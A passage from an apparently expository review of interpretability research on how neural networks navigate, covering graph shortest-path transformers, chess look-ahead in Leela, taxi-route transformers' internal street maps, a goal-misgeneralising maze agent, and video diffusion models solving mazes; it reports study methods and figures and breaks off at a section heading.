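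In the network that Cohen and colleagues studied, the first layer seems to place the edges of the graph in a space where edges that are close in the graph are also close to each other. The arrangement resembles one from *spectral graph theory*, which derives coordinates from a matrix that records which edges meet. In a single corridor, the first of these coordinates changes steadily from one end to the other, so an agent can reach the far end by always moving towards that end's value. Cohen and colleagues found no sign that the network builds long routes out of shorter ones, as Dijkstra's algorithm does.

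In the second layer, some attention heads look at the edges that touch the current node and others at the edges that touch the target. From this, the researchers derived a simple procedure:

1. Find the coordinates of every edge that touches the current node or the target.
2. Measure the distance from each edge at the current node to each edge at the target.
3. Take the edge at the current node that is closest to any edge at the target, and repeat from the next node.

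This procedure found a shortest path in 99.32 percent of the test cases. That is a best-case figure, because one coordinate was enough for about 80 percent of the graphs and the researchers used more for the rest.

The evidence that the network itself works this way is suggestive. Distances between edges in the network had a correlation of 0.92 with distances in the spectral arrangement. The procedure also implies that a network with vectors of only 32 numbers should not have enough room for the coordinates of a 10-node graph, which can have up to 45 edges. Such a network indeed could not learn the task, but it did learn when the graphs had at most 25 edges. However, Cohen and colleagues did not test whether moving an edge in this space would change the path accordingly.

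If their account is right, the network finds shortest paths with a learned heuristic. Like the agent that stalled beside the wall on the small grid, it takes whichever step seems to lead nearest the target. It does much better than that agent because its distance estimates depend on the graph's connections and so account for walls. The network's errors are also consistent with this account. They were most common when the graph had many other routes only slightly longer than the shortest, where a small error in the estimates is enough to make the network choose a wrong step.

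### Looking ahead in chess

There is also evidence of look-ahead in a chess network that was not trained for an experiment. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the transformer that proposes moves in the chess program Leela Chess Zero, without the program's separate search. The transformer treats each square of the board as a token. The researchers chose 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker version did not. They slightly changed each position so that the best move was different, then copied the activations of one square at a time from the altered position into the original, a method called *activation patching*. In the tenth layer, patching the square where the player's second move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to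 13 percent. Excluding the altered square and the destination of the first move, the largest effect from any other square averaged 0.55. A probe predicted the player's second move with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for an untrained network. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines of play. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) examined 609 puzzles with two about equally good lines. Patching a later move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other, as expected if the network compares them, although Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

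### Why an editable map does not imply search

An edit like the one in Terry shows that the network uses its map, but not that it searches. Backward chaining, set merging and greedy steps through a space of edges all use the maze's connections, so any of the three could produce a new route after an edit. The networks whose paths went through walls show that a network can hold a readable map without following it consistently. A network can also give good directions without an accurate map, as transformers trained on taxi rides did.

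Like DT-Net, Stan and Terry were trained on mazes without loops, so their training did not require them to compare routes. Adding a connection can create a loop and with it a second route. If a model then changes its route, the change could have several causes, including the unusual strength of the added signal.

A better test would use a network trained on mazes with loops. The experimenters would choose a maze with two routes to the target and edit connections far from the fork, so that the longer route becomes the shorter one while both stay open. A rule based only on the squares around the fork would not respond to the edit. Set merging should not respond either, because the target remains reachable both ways. A network that compares lengths should switch routes at its first move. A network that moves greedily through a space like the one Cohen and colleagues describe might also switch,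 so the experimenters would also have to check whether the activations represent both routes before the network moves.

Even a network that works out the best route may not take it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, returned to the Leela transformer and read off the move it would make after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, the right move ranked first in a middle layer but no longer did by the last. Patching and probes gave much the same results in these puzzles as in the solved ones, so the look-ahead was still working. In 68.3 percent of these cases, the network replaced the solution with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play. Steering the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats recovered 71.7 percent of the lost solutions, but also made it fail some puzzles it had previously solved.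 A maze network could in principle do something similar, finding a detour in its middle layers and then outputting the habitual route.

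## Taxi-route transformers under forced detours

Stan and Terry received a list of every connection in a maze before they generated a route through it. A network trained only on example routes through a city gets no such list, so any street map it has must be stored in its weights. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan to test whether they would learn the street map from the routes alone.

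The map of Manhattan is a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way street segments, each labelled with one of eight compass directions. A ride consists of the starting intersection, the destination, a list of moves such as "north, north-east, north", and an end token. The list does not name the intersections along the way, so the network can track the taxi's position only if it has learned where each move leads.

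The taxi records gave only pickup and drop-off points, so the researchers generated the routes themselves:

| Training rides | How the researchers made them | Number of rides | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Shortest route between each pickup and drop-off | 2.9 million | 12 layers, 89 million weights |
| Noisy shortest paths | Shortest routes after adding random traffic delays, in 50 versions | 31 million | 48 layers, 1.5 billion weights |
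| Random walks | Random legal moves from a random intersection | 91 million | 48 layers, 1.5 billion weights |

The destination of a random walk is just the place where it stops. A walk that ended in the north is more likely to have gone north at any given step, so a network trained to predict the next move can learn to favour moves towards the destination, even though the walk was not heading there.

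For origin-destination pairs that were not in their training data, all three networks produced routes that used only real streets and reached the destination 96 to 99 percent of the time. The network trained on shortest paths found the shortest route 97 percent of the time.

### Two tests for a hidden map

A network can choose legal moves without knowing much about its surroundings. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns, each holding 1,000 discs, until the board is full. A player who picks columns at random makes a legal move more than 99 percent of the time.

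They therefore designed two tests of moves further ahead. The *compression* test uses two routes of equal length that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. A network with an accurate map should continue both in the same way. The network generates 30 continuations of the first route, and the pair passes only if the network also gives every move in them a probability above 1 percent after the second route. The *distinction* test uses routes that lead to different intersections or have different destinations, and checks whether the network accepts a continuation only where it is legal.

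| Training rides | Most likely move is legal | Probe reads the current intersection | Compression score | Legal differences found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | about 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Noisy shortest paths | about 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The scores depend on the threshold. With a threshold of one in a million, the random-walk network scored 99 percent on compression but found only 11 percent of the legal differences. When the researchers compared only the next move after each route, the same network scored 100 percent on compression, so its continuations differed only later in the ride.

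Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each network's directions. They generated rides between 6,400 random pairs of intersections and gave them to an algorithm that starts with the real intersections but no streets. When a move follows a real street, the algorithm adds that street. Otherwise, it invents a street to the nearby intersection from which the rest of the ride fits best.

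The map for the random-walk network included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that passed over others. As a control, the researchers mislabelled random moves in correct rides at the same rate as the network's errors. The map built from these rides was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network's internal map was incoherent and that its mistakes were not just slips in writing out a correct map.

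### Forcing the taxi off its route

The detour test replaces some of the network's moves with other legal ones. Random detours use any legal move, while adversarial detours use the one that the network considers least likely. The test always leaves a way to reach the destination within the limit of 100 moves. The table gives the share of rides that stayed legal and arrived:

| Chance of a forced move at each step | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
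|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths, random detours | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths, random detours | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks, random detours | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |
| Shortest paths, adversarial detours | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths, adversarial detours | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks, adversarial detours | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

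The shortest-path network's training rides average about 38 moves. If each move has a 1 percent chance of being forced, roughly 68 percent of rides that long (0.99³⁸) have no forced moves. The network completed 69 percent of rides with random detours and 66 percent with adversarial ones, so a single forced move was probably enough to make almost any ride fail.

The random-walk network's test was easier in one respect, because its destinations were typically only nine moves away. But shorter rides cannot explain why the networks respond differently to a forced move. At a 10 percent detour rate, a taxi that wanders for a few dozen moves almost always faces at least one detour, and the random-walk network still completed practically every ride.

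MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024), a news article about the study, overlooks this difference when it says that the detours made all the navigation networks fail. It also quotes Vafa as saying that accuracy fell to 67 percent after closing 1 percent of the streets, but the published test forces the taxi to make a different turn and closes no streets. The network can then go straight back to the street it was on if the streets allow it.

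Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in the board game Othello. A network trained on championship games completed about two thirds of games legally when 1 percent of its moves were replaced at random, while one trained on randomly generated games completed 99 percent. Championship players avoid most bad positions, so their games contain few examples of what can follow a bad move.

### A faithful map in the random-walk network

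Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internals of the large random-walk network and disputed the conclusion about its map. For each intersection, they averaged the network's activations over many visits and subtracted the average for all intersections. They call the resulting direction in activation space, which represents that intersection, an *intersection feature*.

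A probe estimated the taxi's position by picking the intersection whose average activations were closest to the current ones. Using layer 18, it was correct on at least 90 percent of visits for 99.6 percent of the intersections tested.

They then edited the position to find out whether the network uses it. In this test, the taxi is at one intersection next to its destination, and the researchers make the activations represent another intersection that is also next to the destination but requires a different final move. If *u*<sub>X</sub> is the feature for the real position and *u*<sub>T</sub> the feature for the false one, the edit to the activations *h* is

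*h*′ = *h* + 1.5*u*<sub>T</sub> − 1.5*u*<sub>X</sub>.

After the edit, the network chose the move that would have reached the destination from the false position in 93 percent of 200 cases. It never did so without the edit, and it did so in 8 percent of cases with random intersection features. In a larger test of 4,202 intersections, the edit worked more than half the time for 94 percent of them.

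The map must also include the streets that connect intersections. Beckmann and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of the eight directions to predict which intersection a move would lead to. The probes were right for 89.2 percent of the legal moves from intersections held out of training. Some of this accuracy may come from geography. The features also encode latitude and longitude, so in a regular street grid a probe could predict many moves correctly by learning the usual block length in each direction.

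In a second test, which did not depend on a trained probe, the researchers inserted the feature for one intersection, gave the network a move, and measured which intersection feature grew most. The feature for the correct next intersection grew most for 76.6 percent of the streets they tested and was among the top five for 93.3 percent.

The network tracks the taxi's position by updating a recent position rather than recalculating it from the full list of moves, so an error can carry over from one step to the next. When the researchers removed the position information stored at earlier steps, their accuracy in reading the current intersection fell from 99.8 to 14.8 percent on rides of about 30 moves. When they left the last six positions intact, it was 91.7 percent. Removing information about the taxi's moves had little effect.

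### A compass for the destination

An accurate position is enough to choose a legal move but not to reach a destination. Beckmann and colleagues found a separate signal for this, which they call the *goal compass*. They sorted activations into 16 groups by the direction from the taxi to its destination and averaged each group. They then combined the averages μ<sub>b</sub>, for directions θ<sub>b</sub>, into two axes:

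*v*<sub>cos</sub> = Σ cos(θ<sub>b</sub>) μ<sub>b</sub>,  *v*<sub>sin</sub> = Σ sin(θ<sub>b</sub>) μ<sub>b</sub>.

The activations' components along these axes, treated as coordinates, give an angle that differs from the true direction of the destination by a median of 18.1 degrees. When the researchers set this angle to a chosen direction for 12 moves, the taxi's overall course also differed from that direction by a median of 18.1 degrees.

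Removing the compass separated the ability to follow streets from the ability to get somewhere:

| Moves from start to destination | Arrives with compass | Arrives without compass | Legal moves without compass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–6 | 100% | 68% | 99.5% |
| 7–11 | 100% | 54% | 99.7% |
| 12–17 | 99% | 38% | 99.6% |
| 18–32 | 94% | 23% | 99.5% |

Removing two random dimensions instead had almost no effect. The intersection feature thus raises the probability of every legal move at the current intersection, while the compass favours the legal moves that lead towards the destination.

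### How overlapping features lead to an illegal move

If the map is accurate, something else must cause the illegal moves. Beckmann and colleagues traced them to the way the network stores its intersections. Most of the variation among more than 4,500 features fits into 244 dimensions, so the features cannot all be at right angles to one another. The average angle between a feature and its nearest neighbour is 48 degrees. Because of this overlap, called *superposition*, a signal for one intersection also partly activates others.

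Suppose the signal for the true intersection has strength *s*, and the cosine of the angle between its feature and a wrong one is *c*. The wrong feature then receives *c*·*s* from the true signal. To overtake the true feature, it needs an extra

*s*(1 − *c*)

from random activity, or noise. The table works this out for some strengths and cosines that the researchers measured. The strength of 509 is the level to which they restored weak signals in their repairs, and the others are typical of increasingly serious errors.

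| Strength of the true signal | Noise needed if *c* = 0.65 | Noise needed if *c* = 0.38 | Noise needed if *c* = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 509 | 178 | 316 | 468 |
| 360 | 126 | 223 | 331 |
| 244 | 85 | 151 | 224 |
| 171 | 60 | 106 | 157 |

In mild errors, a typical feature had noise of about 56, but a few of the thousands of features will have much more. As the true signal weakens, noise can therefore activate intersections whose features are less and less like those of the true intersection.

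The network places intersections with the same legal moves close together in activation space, which Beckmann and colleagues call *affordance packing*. They sorted the intersections into 104 groups by legal moves and found that 91 percent of the features were closer to their own group's average than to any other group's. When the signal for the true intersection is only slightly weak, the wrong intersection that replaces it usually has the same legal moves, so the next move is still legal. The network can then recover its position from the earlier steps.

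When the signal is weaker, the network confuses the true intersection with another that typically shares only a third of its legal moves with the true one. The network may then choose a move that is legal at the wrong intersection but not where the taxi is. At the weakest signal levels, the two intersections typically have no legal moves in common.

These errors appeared in rides between random pairs of intersections, similar to the rides used to reconstruct the map. About 8.5 percent of the rides contained an illegal move. In just over half of the illegal moves, a wrong intersection was the most active. In another 24 percent, the true intersection was the most active, but wrong ones still made an illegal move likely. A further 16 percent occurred late in rides, when a signal to give up and stop was also active.

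Two interventions support this explanation. Weakening the position signal in healthy states and adding noise produced illegal moves. Restoring the signal just before an illegal move cut the probability of illegal moves by 56 percent in the moderately serious errors and by 75 percent in the most serious ones. Random edits of the same size had much less effect.

The same process could explain why Vafa and colleagues got a better map from mislabelled rides than from rides the network generated. After a mislabelled move, the ride continues from the correct next intersection, so the algorithm can fit the move by adding a short false street. A network that has lost track of its position may continue as if it were somewhere else, and the algorithm has to add a longer false street to that place. The algorithm assumes that every move comes from one fixed map and a correct position, so it draws errors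 about position as errors in the map.

### What many forced moves do together

A single forced move does little harm to the random-walk network. Beckmann and colleagues found that the position signal and the noise changed about as much after a forced move as after one the network had chosen. The damage comes from repeated forced moves. In the adversarial test with a 75 percent detour rate, these moves usually lead away from the destination, so the taxi is often still far from it after many moves. States with at least 40 moves made and at least 20 still to go make up 32.3 percent of the detour test but only 0.4 percent of ordinary rides. The network also assigns low probability to the forced routes. The position signal is weaker both in those states and on low-probability routes.

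The compression test has a related problem. In all 146 pairs of routes the researchers examined, they could read the correct shared intersection after both routes, even though 94 of the pairs failed the test. When they kept the routes the same and moved the destination further away, the pass rate fell from 98 percent for destinations up to 4 moves away to 17 percent for those 61 or more moves away. The continuations had become longer and contained more illegal moves, but the two routes were no harder to recognise as equivalent.

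The pass rule also makes it harder for pairs with long continuations to pass, because a pair fails if even one move falls below the probability threshold. Thirty continuations of 85 moves contain 2,550 moves. If each move independently had a 0.03 percent chance of falling below the threshold, fewer than half of the pairs would pass, compared with 86 percent for continuations of 17 moves.

The original finding still holds. Vafa and colleagues define a network as having recovered the map if it accepts all legal sequences of moves and no others, and the random-walk network fails by that definition. But their tests do not show whether it fails because its map is wrong or because it loses track of its position on a correct map. The internal evidence strongly suggests that this network loses track of its position.

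### What the repair leaves unexplained

If a weak position signal causes the failures, strengthening it should help. After every move, Beckmann and colleagues added the feature for the taxi's true intersection in layer 11:

| Test | Without the repair | With the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Rides between random pairs that stay on real streets | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Adversarial detour rides that reach the destination | 63.1% | 71.9% |
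| Compression score | 52.4% | 69.1% |

The repair prevented about two thirds of the illegal rides between random pairs but only about a quarter of the detour failures. In a separate run of 10,000 detour rides without the repair, 25.6 percent ended in an illegal move and 10.7 percent stopped in the wrong place. Even if all the detour failures the repair prevented were illegal moves, most of the illegal moves would remain.

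One reason may be that the edit was too weak. It added a fixed amount in one layer without removing the noise. Nearly half of the illegal moves in the detour test were of the most serious type, in which the true and wrong features have little in common. Another may be that localisation is not the only difficulty. The test can keep forcing the taxi away until it has barely enough moves left to reach its destination. A network that only heads in roughly the right direction could then run out of moves even with a perfect position signal.

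Replacing a nearby destination with a distant one, without changing the moves so far, weakened the signal in 86.5 percent of cases. Beckmann and colleagues suspect that the network learned this adjustment, but they do not know what purpose it serves.

### Why shortest paths teach a weaker map

The defence of the random-walk network does not apply to the other two networks. Beckmann and colleagues measured all three the same way, along with two smaller networks that Teoh and colleagues trained on random walks. The compass error is the median angle between the direction the researchers imposed and the direction the taxi took. Directions chosen at random would give an error of about 90 degrees.

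| Network | Intersections read reliably | Streets recovered by probes | Compass error | Random-pair rides on real streets | Adversarial detour success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 23.5% | 25.8° | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | 12.2% | 23.2° | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walks, large | 99.6% | 89.2% | 18.1° | 91.5% | 63.1% |
| Random walks, small | 99.7% | 81.9% | 17.3° | 96.7% | 77.5% |
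| Random walks, small, next-latent training | 99.9% | 94.8% | 17.6° | 97.3% | 78.5% |

The networks trained on shortest paths can head in the right direction but represent the street layout poorly. Size and the amount of training cannot explain this, because the network trained on noisy shortest paths has the same architecture as the large random-walk network and processed more training tokens, about 8.4 billion compared with 4.7 billion.

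How poor the map looks depends on the method used to read it. In a separate experiment on the shortest-path network, a trained probe identified the current intersection 92.3 percent of the time, compared with 53.9 percent for the averaged features, so the network evidently contains much of the information about its position. But edits along the probe's directions changed the next move as intended in only 20.5 percent of cases, compared with 35.5 percent for the averaged features. With both methods, editing the position affected the network's moves much less than it did in the random-walk network.

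The training rides may explain this. They follow shortest paths, so they never show a taxi taking a wrong turn and finding its way back. A network can predict them well from the general direction of travel and familiar stretches of road. Random walks contain wrong turns, loops and returns, so recent moves are a poor guide to the next one, and the network has to learn which streets leave the current intersection.

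This makes the shortest-path network the most habit-like of the taxi networks. It handles new pairs of origin and destination, so it has not memorised whole rides. But the 2.9 million training rides cover about 14 percent of all possible pairs, and many new rides will largely follow streets that the network has seen in the same order. Its compass alone is too imprecise to explain why 97 percent of its routes are the shortest possible. Familiar stretches of road may account for the rest, though nobody has traced how the network chooses between them.

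Experiments on much smaller maps support the link with training data. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on 4-by-4 grids. One learned to predict random walks, and others learned to write shortest paths after reading a walk that revealed the grid. The random-walk network had combined past directions into a position by layer 8, so erasing all information about those directions from that layer onwards did not reduce its accuracy on loops of 4 to 12 moves. The shortest-path networks needed the past directions in every layer.

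One of the shortest-path networks was perfect on its own task but found only 3.6 percent of straight routes across a 5-by-5 grid. Further training with random walks as input raised this to 78 percent, but the network still relied on past directions in the same way. The comparison with the random-walk network does not isolate the effect of the data, because that network only had to predict legal steps, while the others had to find a route.

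### Compass first, map later

Beckmann and colleagues also trained their own small random-walk network and tested it at intervals. After 1,500 training updates, they could read the exact set of legal moves from the network for 87 percent of intersections, and the compass error was already down to 25 degrees. But they could reliably identify only 9 percent of intersections, and the network completed only 4 percent of adversarial detour rides. By 10,000 updates, identification had risen to 71 percent and ride completion to 29 percent. By the end of training, at 300,000 updates, they had reached 99.6 and 77 percent.

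The network thus first learned which moves are possible at each type of intersection and roughly where the destination is, and only later learned to tell similar intersections apart. Like the finished shortest-path networks, the half-trained network could head roughly towards the destination but could not locate itself accurately. Detour success rose as localisation improved, although other abilities improved over the same period.

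Grouping places by their legal moves can also be a sign of a poor model. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on Othello and then retrained them on small, artificial tasks about the board. The networks tended to give the same answer for different boards with the same legal moves, as if they had learned the legal moves instead of the board. In the taxi network, similar grouping limits the harm from localisation errors. The findings are compatible because the taxi network keeps intersections within a group distinct enough to identify, which a network that stored only legal moves could not do.

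### Training a network to predict its own next state

A transformer can look back at every earlier move, so ordinary training does not force it to summarise a ride in its latest activations. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, added a second task to encourage this. As well as predicting the next move, the transformer has to produce activations from which a small helper network *g* can predict the activations that follow:

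*ĥ*<sub>t+1</sub> = *g*(*h*<sub>t</sub>, *x*<sub>t+1</sub>).

The transformer's final activation vector after step *t* is *h*<sub>t</sub>, and the next move is *x*<sub>t+1</sub>. Training reduces the difference between the helper's prediction *ĥ*<sub>t+1</sub> and the actual vector *h*<sub>t+1</sub>. The helper has no access to earlier moves, so *h*<sub>t</sub> must contain whatever the helper needs from them, including the taxi's position and destination. To predict how the position changes, the helper also needs information about the streets. The researchers discard the helper after training.

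Small transformers were trained on the random walks for six rounds instead of one. With random detours at a rate of 75 percent, the next-latent network completed 95 percent of rides, compared with 85 percent for an otherwise similar network with ordinary training. Their compression scores were 71 and 65 percent, respectively. A network trained to predict several future moves also completed 95 percent of the detour rides, so the higher completion rate is not specific to next-latent training.

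Under the adversarial detours that Beckmann and colleagues used, the advantage shrank to one percentage point (78.5 percent against 77.5 percent). Next-latent training did improve the street map and halved the rate of localisation errors on rides between random pairs. Both small networks beat the large one on detours, although their maps were not clearly better. They lost track of their position less often, perhaps because they had trained for longer.

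Changing the task helps much less when the training rides are all shortest paths. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained 12-layer transformers on the original shortest-path data to predict up to eight future moves. They also trained the networks to keep these longer predictions close to the activations they compute when they actually follow the route. With only 1 percent of moves forced, success rose from 69.2 to 73.3 percent and compression from 11 to 14 percent. About two thirds of these rides would have no forced moves, so even the best version probably recovered in no more than about one in six of the rest.

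In these results, the choice of training rides appears to matter much more than the choice of training task. But nobody has reported next-latent training on the shortest-path rides, where it might still do better than predicting several moves.

### A map and a compass without a search

Beckmann and colleagues show that the random-walk network uses a map, but they describe no mechanism that generates several routes or compares where those routes lead. The mechanisms they found amount to a learned heuristic in which the taxi takes a legal street that leads roughly towards its destination. A similar rule got stuck beside a wall on the small grid in the first section. Manhattan's regular streets have fewer such traps, and a network trained on random walks wanders enough to escape some of them.

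A single direction in the activations controls this wandering. Without steering, the network's successful routes averaged 3.7 times the length of the shortest path. Steering along that direction reduced this to 1.26 times, although slightly fewer rides reached their destinations. A network can therefore find fairly direct routes by heading more strictly toward the destination, and there is no sign that it compares route lengths.

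A better test for search would use intersections where the shortest legal route first leads away from the destination, for instance because of one-way streets. The compass should favour the wrong move there. If the network consistently made the right move, researchers could look for a representation of the streets ahead that overrides the compass.

The detour test cannot provide this evidence, because all the streets stay open and the taxi can recover by locating itself and heading for the destination again. It also cannot show how the network would respond to a blocked street. The Sokoban network's input included the new wall, but the taxi network's input cannot represent a road closure. An experimenter would have to remove the street from the network's internal map and then check whether the taxi changed its route before reaching the closure.

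## Networks that follow a learned direction or commit early to a route

The taxi network's goal compass pointed roughly towards whatever destination it was given, but a network can also learn one fixed direction and keep following it when the goal is elsewhere. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco and colleagues, 2021) describes such networks. The agent, a mouse, starts in the bottom left corner of a maze and earns 10 points for reaching a piece of cheese. After training with the cheese always in the top right corner, the agent ignored cheese in other places and walked to that corner. Researchers call it *goal misgeneralisation* when an agent still navigates competently but towards something other than the intended goal. Letting the cheese appear in a wider region during training made the agent more likely to follow the cheese, although it kept using the location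 as a substitute until the region was quite large.

### Cheese or corner

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined one of these networks, trained on mazes with the cheese somewhere in the top right 5-by-5 squares. The network has 15 convolutional layers and no memory, so it computes each move from scratch using a picture of the whole maze.

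The mazes have no loops, and the paths to the cheese and to the corner often start together and split at a fork. Mini and colleagues collected 5,239 mazes that had such a fork and had the cheese outside the training region. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them. In the others, it usually headed for the corner but sometimes stopped short or ended up elsewhere.

A statistical model predicted which of these would happen with 82.4 percent accuracy from three distances. The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when any of them was large:

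- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner
- the number of steps from the fork to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese

The first matters most. Without it, accuracy falls to 75.9 percent, whereas dropping either of the others lowers accuracy by less than one point. The third is the most revealing, because a straight line ignores walls and only the number of steps affects how soon the agent gets its reward. But the evidence for it is weak, because the two distances from the fork are closely correlated, and in 12 other networks with different training regions, the straight-line effect vanished in three and reversed in one.

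Whether the agent goes to the cheese clearly depends to some extent on the number of steps, not only on the straight-line distance. In one pair of mazes, Mini and colleagues lengthened the path to the cheese but kept the straight-line distances the same, and the agent became far less likely to go for it.

### Moving the goal with one activation

Halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid. In 11 of them, Mini and colleagues saw high activations at the position of the cheese. To check what these channels contribute, they replaced the activations with those from another maze. The most likely move at the fork changed in 11 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40 percent when it was in a different place. The channels seem to carry mainly the position of the cheese, but also something else that affects the agent's moves.

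The researchers then set a single activation in one of these channels, out of 32,768 at that stage of the network, to a high value. The agent often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how reliably this works, they used the score

*P* = (*p*₁ · *p*₂ · … · *p*<sub>t</sub>)<sup>1/t</sup>,

where *p*₁ to *p*<sub>t</sub> are the probabilities of the *t* moves along the direct path to the target. On 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, the score averaged 0.647 over all possible targets. Editing all 11 channels raised it to 0.695.

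These scores differ from success rates. If every move on a ten-square path had a probability of 0.647, the agent would follow the whole path only about 1.3 percent of the time, though it could still reach the target after leaving the path. The edit worked less well for targets far from the path to the top right corner. Putting real cheese on the target worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

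Mini and colleagues also steered the network with whole patterns of activation. They recorded how the cheese changed the activations at the start of a maze. When they subtracted this difference at every move, the agent mostly ignored the cheese. Adding a similar "top right" pattern drew the agent towards the corner. But adding the cheese pattern did not make the agent seek cheese more, and subtracting the corner pattern did not make it avoid the corner.

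### Where the pull towards the corner appears

Another researcher later traced part of the corner-seeking tendency to the last convolutional layer, shortly before the network chooses a move. A high total in one channel there means "go up", and in another it means "go right". These signals reliably mark the way to the cheese when it is in the training region, but often mark the way to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere, and the agent still follows them. In a sample of forks where the "right" channel was strongly active, the agent went right 98 percent of the time, but the cheese was in that direction only 33 percent of the time.

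The "up" channel helps cause the mistake. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner, the agent found the cheese 40 percent of the time normally and 52 percent of the time when the channel was set to zero. The remaining failures suggest that other parts of the network also steer the agent towards the corner. It is still unclear why these channels respond to the path to the corner.

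### A replaceable goal or a sum of pulls

The one-activation edit looks as if it gives a new destination to a built-in route finder. But a route finder with a replaceable goal should reach any target about equally well, and this network does much better with targets near its usual path. A sum of separate pulls fits the results better. In a simple model, each move *a* at a fork gets the score

*S*(*a*) = *c*·*C*(*a*) + *k*·*K*(*a*) + *e*·*E*(*a*).

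*C*(*a*) is 1 if the move leads to the cheese and 0 otherwise, and *K*(*a*) and *E*(*a*) do the same for the corner and the edited target. The weights *c*, *k* and *e* are the strengths of the pulls towards the cheese, the corner and the edited target. Suppose the corner has a pull of 1, the cheese 0.8 and the edit 0.5. The unedited agent goes to the corner. An edit on the cheese's side of the fork raises the total pull on that side to 1.3, so the agent goes that way instead. If the cheese is removed, the same edit gives that side a pull of only 0.5, and the agent still goes to the corner.

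This model explains why targets off the path to the corner are harder to reach. It also fits Mini and colleagues' finding that subtracting the cheese pattern and adding the corner pattern at the same time produced both effects. It does not explain why the edits work in only one direction, unless some of the pulls are already at their maximum or minimum.

The sum describes how the network chooses a destination, but not how it finds the way there. The path to a target on the left may begin with a move to the right, so the network has to use the walls to work out which move leads to the target. Nobody has traced how it does this. In mazes without loops, a method like dead-end filling would be enough to find the path.

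*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a newer version of the task, built to compare training methods. It places blocks at random, so there can be several shortest paths to the cheese. Researchers could use this version to test whether an agent that heads for the wrong corner still takes a shortest path there.

### Video models that settle the route early

Video models can also attempt mazes. The user supplies a picture of a maze and a written instruction, and the model generates a short video of a character walking to the goal. Most video models use *diffusion*, which starts from random noise and removes it over a fixed number of steps, revising all the frames at every step.

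This makes it possible to watch the route form. During training, the network sees mixtures of a clean video *x*₀ and noise ε,

*x*<sub>t</sub> = (1 − *t*)*x*₀ + *t*ε,

and learns to predict *v* = ε − *x*₀. Subtracting *t*·*v* from *x*<sub>t</sub> leaves *x*₀, so researchers can calculate the network's current guess at the finished video after any step.

In *Video Models Reason Early*, Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky (2026) tested video models mainly with a game in which an elf has to reach a gift without stepping on frozen lakes. They mapped how much movement each of a model's intermediate guesses at the video contained on each square, and compared this with the finished video. For Wan2.2, which takes 40 steps to generate a video, the similarity on 4-by-4 mazes averaged 93 percent after five steps and was nearly perfect after ten.

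The comparison ignores the order in which the elf visits squares, but a second experiment also points to early commitment. The researchers added noise back to an unfinished video and let the model complete it again. The new route differed from the old one by at most 25 percent, compared with 68 percent for videos that started from different noise. Much of the route therefore depends on the initial random noise.

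Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Video Reasoning*, interpret the early steps as a search. In one of their mazes, the first guesses show a robot on an upper and a lower route at the same time, and then the upper one fades. They found such overlapping candidates in 72 percent of 200 examples from various tasks and compare the process to breadth-first search. Such a search is compatible with early commitment if the model chooses between the candidates in the first few steps.

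However, the training method would produce overlapping routes even without a search. While most of the video is still noise, many finished videos are possible, and the guess with the smallest expected squared error is their average. The average of a video with the upper route and one with the lower route shows two faint robots. Wang and colleagues argue that the candidate routes are more than ordinary blur because they are recognisable solutions to the task, but two solutions would also be recognisable in an average. It would be stronger evidence of search if a route faded because of where it leads, for example if blocking one of the two routes made it disappear.

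Wang and colleagues also show videos in which the model corrects an early mistake. He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *VGI-Bench*, counted such corrections in four openly available models and found almost none. Between one checkpoint and the next, at most 0.9 percent of the videos changed from a wrong solution to a right one, and none did after the fourth step. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 117 videos, so 0.9 percent would be one video.

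Changes from one wrong solution to another were much more common, at 23 percent between steps 4 and 10 and 25 percent between steps 10 and 20. The plans in this sample therefore settled later than the elf's routes, perhaps because the tasks were more varied, but the revisions hardly ever helped.

### When the gift is near but the way is blocked

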